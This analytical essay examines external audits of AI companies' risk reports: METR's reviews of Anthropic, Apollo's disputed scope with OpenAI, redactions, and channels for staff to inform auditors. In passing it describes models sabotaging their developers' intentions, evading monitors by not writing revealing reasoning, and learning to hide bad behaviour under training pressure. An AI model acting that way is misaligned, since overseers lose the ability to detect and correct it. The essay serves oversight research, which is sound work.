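Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that this reasoning weakens when disclosure has a cost, for instance because competitors learn something useful. Suppose publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. A company at the borderline score *t* gets *t* − 10 if it publishes. If it stays silent, readers give it *t*/2, the average of the silent companies, whose scores run from 0 to *t*. These are equal at *t* = 20, so companies below 20 stay silent, and their average is 10. At a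 cost of 30 points, the borderline rises to 60 and the silent average to 30. At 50 points, no company gains by publishing, so readers learn nothing from a company's silence.

Readers of a redacted audit should ask how much the missing passage would have helped a competitor. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the assessment of research speed removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. Methods for speeding up AI research are very valuable to competitors, so Anthropic might have withheld them whether or not they supported METR's conclusion. A competitor would gain much less from learning that a monitoring tool had failed for two weeks, so readers should be more suspicious if a company redacted that after fixing the tool.

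Others can weigh or dispute a finding whose evidence is withheld only if they know roughly what is missing. For the 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to comment on the scope of Anthropic's redactions, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic (2025) said it redacted some text because releasing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, and other text because it was too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify releasing it.

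METR confirmed that the redactions were fairly small, fell under those two headings and were all marked where they occurred. Readers could therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic had not removed anything without marking it. METR found only two redacted items material to its assessment: an estimate of how much more effective computing power Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model, and details about how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. At METR's suggestion, the public report mentioned that Anthropic had shared them.

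METR could not directly verify the estimate of computing power, however. On that point readers were relying on METR, which was relying on Anthropic.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

METR agreed with Anthropic in 2025 that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's main disagreement was that the model might pursue sabotage almost by instinct, without writing any reasoning a monitor could catch.

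The review also shows how an auditor can improve a company's evidence by asking questions. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for admitting to bad behaviour may learn to stop admitting it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

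An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the final 12 were new, and Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by changing its report. But the totals don't show which of METR's objections led to changes and which METR dropped after seeing private evidence. Anthropic's report team wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that it largely agreed with METR's review and an internal one, though not with every concern, and that more discussion could have settled some of the differences.

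In 2026 METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised reports, with an appendix on what had changed, and recommended that readers use the original review. This helps readers see whether a company answered a criticism or left it unanswered.

The March 2026 review covered sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. METR was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

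METR was harsher in May about a different section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one in its summary. Reviewers can easily spot an error like that if they have the individual answers, but not from a total alone.

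METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests indicated that the model could not do this kind of research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

In both reviews, METR's agreement depended partly on evidence that did not come from Anthropic, and the public can check some of that evidence. A reader who doubts the March verdict can look for incidents involving Opus 4.6. But if only a company's own staff use a model, the public has no such record, and the auditor has to rely much more on what the company provides.

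The terms of the reviews also varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their review entirely. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, under terms that predated embedded access. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's review of their work. That is reassuring about the review that appeared, but a veto does more harm when a company uses it, because readers may never learn that a critical review existed.

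### Just under a factor of two

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* is the clearest case of a private version that differed from the public one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven research, which the LessWrong forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". The public report acknowledged that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

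METR had read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private numbers, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

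A year at 1.97 times the old rate brings as much progress as 23.6 months did before, compared with 24 months at exactly twice the rate. The public wording would also have fitted an acceleration of 1.3, at which a year brings less than 16 months of progress. Anthropic's sentence may well have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold.

"Not yet" also didn't convey the uncertainty. If an estimate is just under two and could easily be off by 0.3 in either direction, there is nearly a 50% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic believed the estimate was too high, which would lower that probability, but "not yet" suggests a probability much closer to zero.

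In its November review, METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing in a passage Mowshowitz quotes that it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it, based on her reading of METR's acceleration assessment and the company's policy.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic and METR therefore ended up fairly close on the policy question but left open whether the July models had met the threshold.

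Without the private version, a critic could have called the public sentence vague but could not have shown that Anthropic's own estimate was so close to two. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, so readers probably know about the private wording only because the company did not redact it. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a company with more to hide could have used the same right to keep the discrepancy secret.

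### When the company disputes the finding

The opening example assumed that the auditor never raises a false alarm. Suppose the auditor wrongly reports a flaw at 5% of the sound companies, or 4 of the 80. An auditor who catches 80% of real flaws would then issue 20 adverse reports, of which 16 (80%) would be right. An auditor who catches only 30% would issue 10, of which 6 (60%) would be right.

An adverse finding is still fairly strong evidence when the company chose what the auditor saw. But some accused companies are innocent, and they need a way to show it.

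A company can usually dispute a finding using its own files. Suppose an auditor reports that a monitor missed a third of the dangerous test cases, and the company replies that the auditor tested an old version. The logs would show which version was tested, but the company has the only copy. If the auditor kept no notes, it can repeat its finding or ask for access again, and neither will look convincing beside a detailed rebuttal. Without published retention terms, outsiders can't tell how well METR or OpenAI's other assessors could defend a finding.

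Readers should be as sceptical of the audited company's rebuttal as of the audit. A company that quotes two helpful log entries has chosen them from a file that nobody else can open. If it lets a neutral expert read the whole file in confidence, the rebuttal deserves much more weight.

It would help if both sides discussed most of their disagreement before the auditor leaves, while they can still open the relevant files. METR and Anthropic did this when they disagreed about the pressure on the model's reasoning. If the two sides cannot agree, the auditor can publish both positions and describe the evidence each relies on.

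### Apollo and OpenAI disagree about scope

In early December 2026 Apollo Research and OpenAI fell out publicly over what Apollo could examine in its four-month pilot. OpenAI had announced in November that Apollo would assess four claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
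3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first of two stages, OpenAI promised models, data, access to researchers, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, and enough computing power for independent tests.

Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, then wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, sided with Apollo and judged the access OpenAI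 offered too limited to assess the four claims.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. Chen referred to initial access, so OpenAI may have intended to provide more later, whereas Meinke was describing the scope of the whole assessment. OpenAI also promised only "selected" models and "relevant" data in its announcement. Their correspondence would probably show whether OpenAI had ruled out a wider scope or postponed it, but outsiders have only the public statements.

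If Meinke is right, the pilot could test the first claim only in part and for one model, and it could provide almost no evidence about the third, which needs records from internal use. Suppose such a narrow look had only a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw that existed somewhere in OpenAI's systems. If the chance of such a flaw was 20% beforehand, a clean report would lower it to 18 ÷ 98, or about 18%. Even a complete set of working papers would not help much, because the limit is on what Apollo may see.

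Complaining publicly might win Apollo better terms, but it could also damage the goodwill Apollo depends on for access to OpenAI. The complaint is therefore probably sincere, though it could still be inaccurate. EconoTimes reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The talks were still going on as of 5 December.

### Saying that redactions mattered

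Several evaluators can now say publicly whether redactions affected their conclusions. This right places little burden on a company and gives readers some idea of how cautious to be. In the opening example, a reader could move from about 10% towards 5% if they believed an auditor's statement that it had chosen its evidence freely. If the auditor instead reported that the company had chosen most of it, the reader should move towards 15%.

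Apollo Research considers its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential to the pilot. It can also describe how redactions affect readers' ability to assess its conclusions, which is broader than a right to say whether the redactions were material. An auditor may be quite sure of a conclusion because it has read the redacted pages, but readers have very little reason to share that confidence.

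Evaluators may hesitate to use this right, however. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. So Transluce will be deciding how bluntly to describe OpenAI's restrictions while still negotiating its next round of access. A contract could reduce this pressure by requiring the evaluator to make a statement on every redaction, so that a critical statement would not look like a hostile choice.

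### A second team with the same access

A second team can catch the first team's mistakes, as reviewers in research enclaves do when they rerun someone else's code. How much this helps depends on why the first team might have missed something. Suppose each team finds 80% of the flaws visible in the evidence, and the teams' errors are independent. If the evidence is complete, every flaw is visible. Suppose also that only 37.5% of flaws are visible when the company selects the evidence, so one team finds 30% of all flaws (0.375 × 0.8).

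| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Complete evidence | Evidence the company selected |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| Two teams | 1.0% | 13.8% |

A second audit team removes most of the remaining doubt if the evidence is complete, but adds very little if the evidence was selected, because neither team can find what was left out. The second team should therefore be free to draw its own sample and ask for files the first team never saw. This is possible only if the company has kept those files.

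Companies can also arrange internal reviews. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team read the same unredacted text as METR in 2025 and wrote its own review, and the August 2026 report includes a review by Anthropic's model, Claude. These reviewers may well find errors, but Anthropic employs the team and built Claude, so neither can reassure readers who suspect that the company selected the evidence.

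### A named body that reads everything

A company that withholds a passage from the public may have no good reason to keep it from a few people who are bound to secrecy. In Verrecchia's model, confidential reading reduces what a company loses by disclosing. If that loss falls from 30 points to 5 in the earlier example, the borderline score drops from 60 to 10, and the average among those who still stay silent drops from 30 to 5. A refusal to show a passage even to a confidential reader should therefore count heavily against the company.

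OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will have this role for Transluce's findings. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition and thought it should at least do so next time.

A body like this could have compared the two versions of that edit before publication and asked Anthropic to write "roughly two". The body would need access to both texts and a duty to compare them, but no special technical skill. The public would benefit more if the body also had to state whether the public version was a fair summary. If the body kept a copy of the full version, a later reader with permission could check that statement.

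It could still miss evidence that the company never gave the auditor, since that would be absent from the full report too.

### Protected channels for staff

Employees may know about a file the auditor never saw, or remember that a monitor was off during a test. METR made some use of such knowledge in 2025. It asked Anthropic to share its answers to the list of assumptions internally, so that staff could notice any false answers. It also asked to interview employees who had not read those answers. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately.

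METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and that interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies. METR also asked whether anyone had reported concerns about the risk report through Anthropic's whistleblowing process. Anthropic replied that the process covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage. This is reassuring only to the extent that staff are willing to use the process.

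Suppose 20 employees know about a serious flaw, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling the auditor. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If fear of losing their jobs cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one tells the auditor falls to about 33%. Colleagues influence one another, so the real figures would differ, but a modest increase in fear could keep much information from an auditor.

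OpenAI has dismissed researchers over allegations that they shared confidential information with METR. The researchers deny wrongdoing. Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had allowed them to share. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, even about things they are free to discuss.

Companies do need to stop staff from passing on secrets unrelated to an audit. They could list in writing the subjects employees may discuss with evaluators, name someone outside the employees' management chain who can answer questions about the limits, and promise not to punish honest mistakes. An evaluator could then receive a tip in confidence and look for the evidence itself. Even if it were barred from publishing the tip, as under Apollo's terms, it could still use the tip to decide which logs to request.
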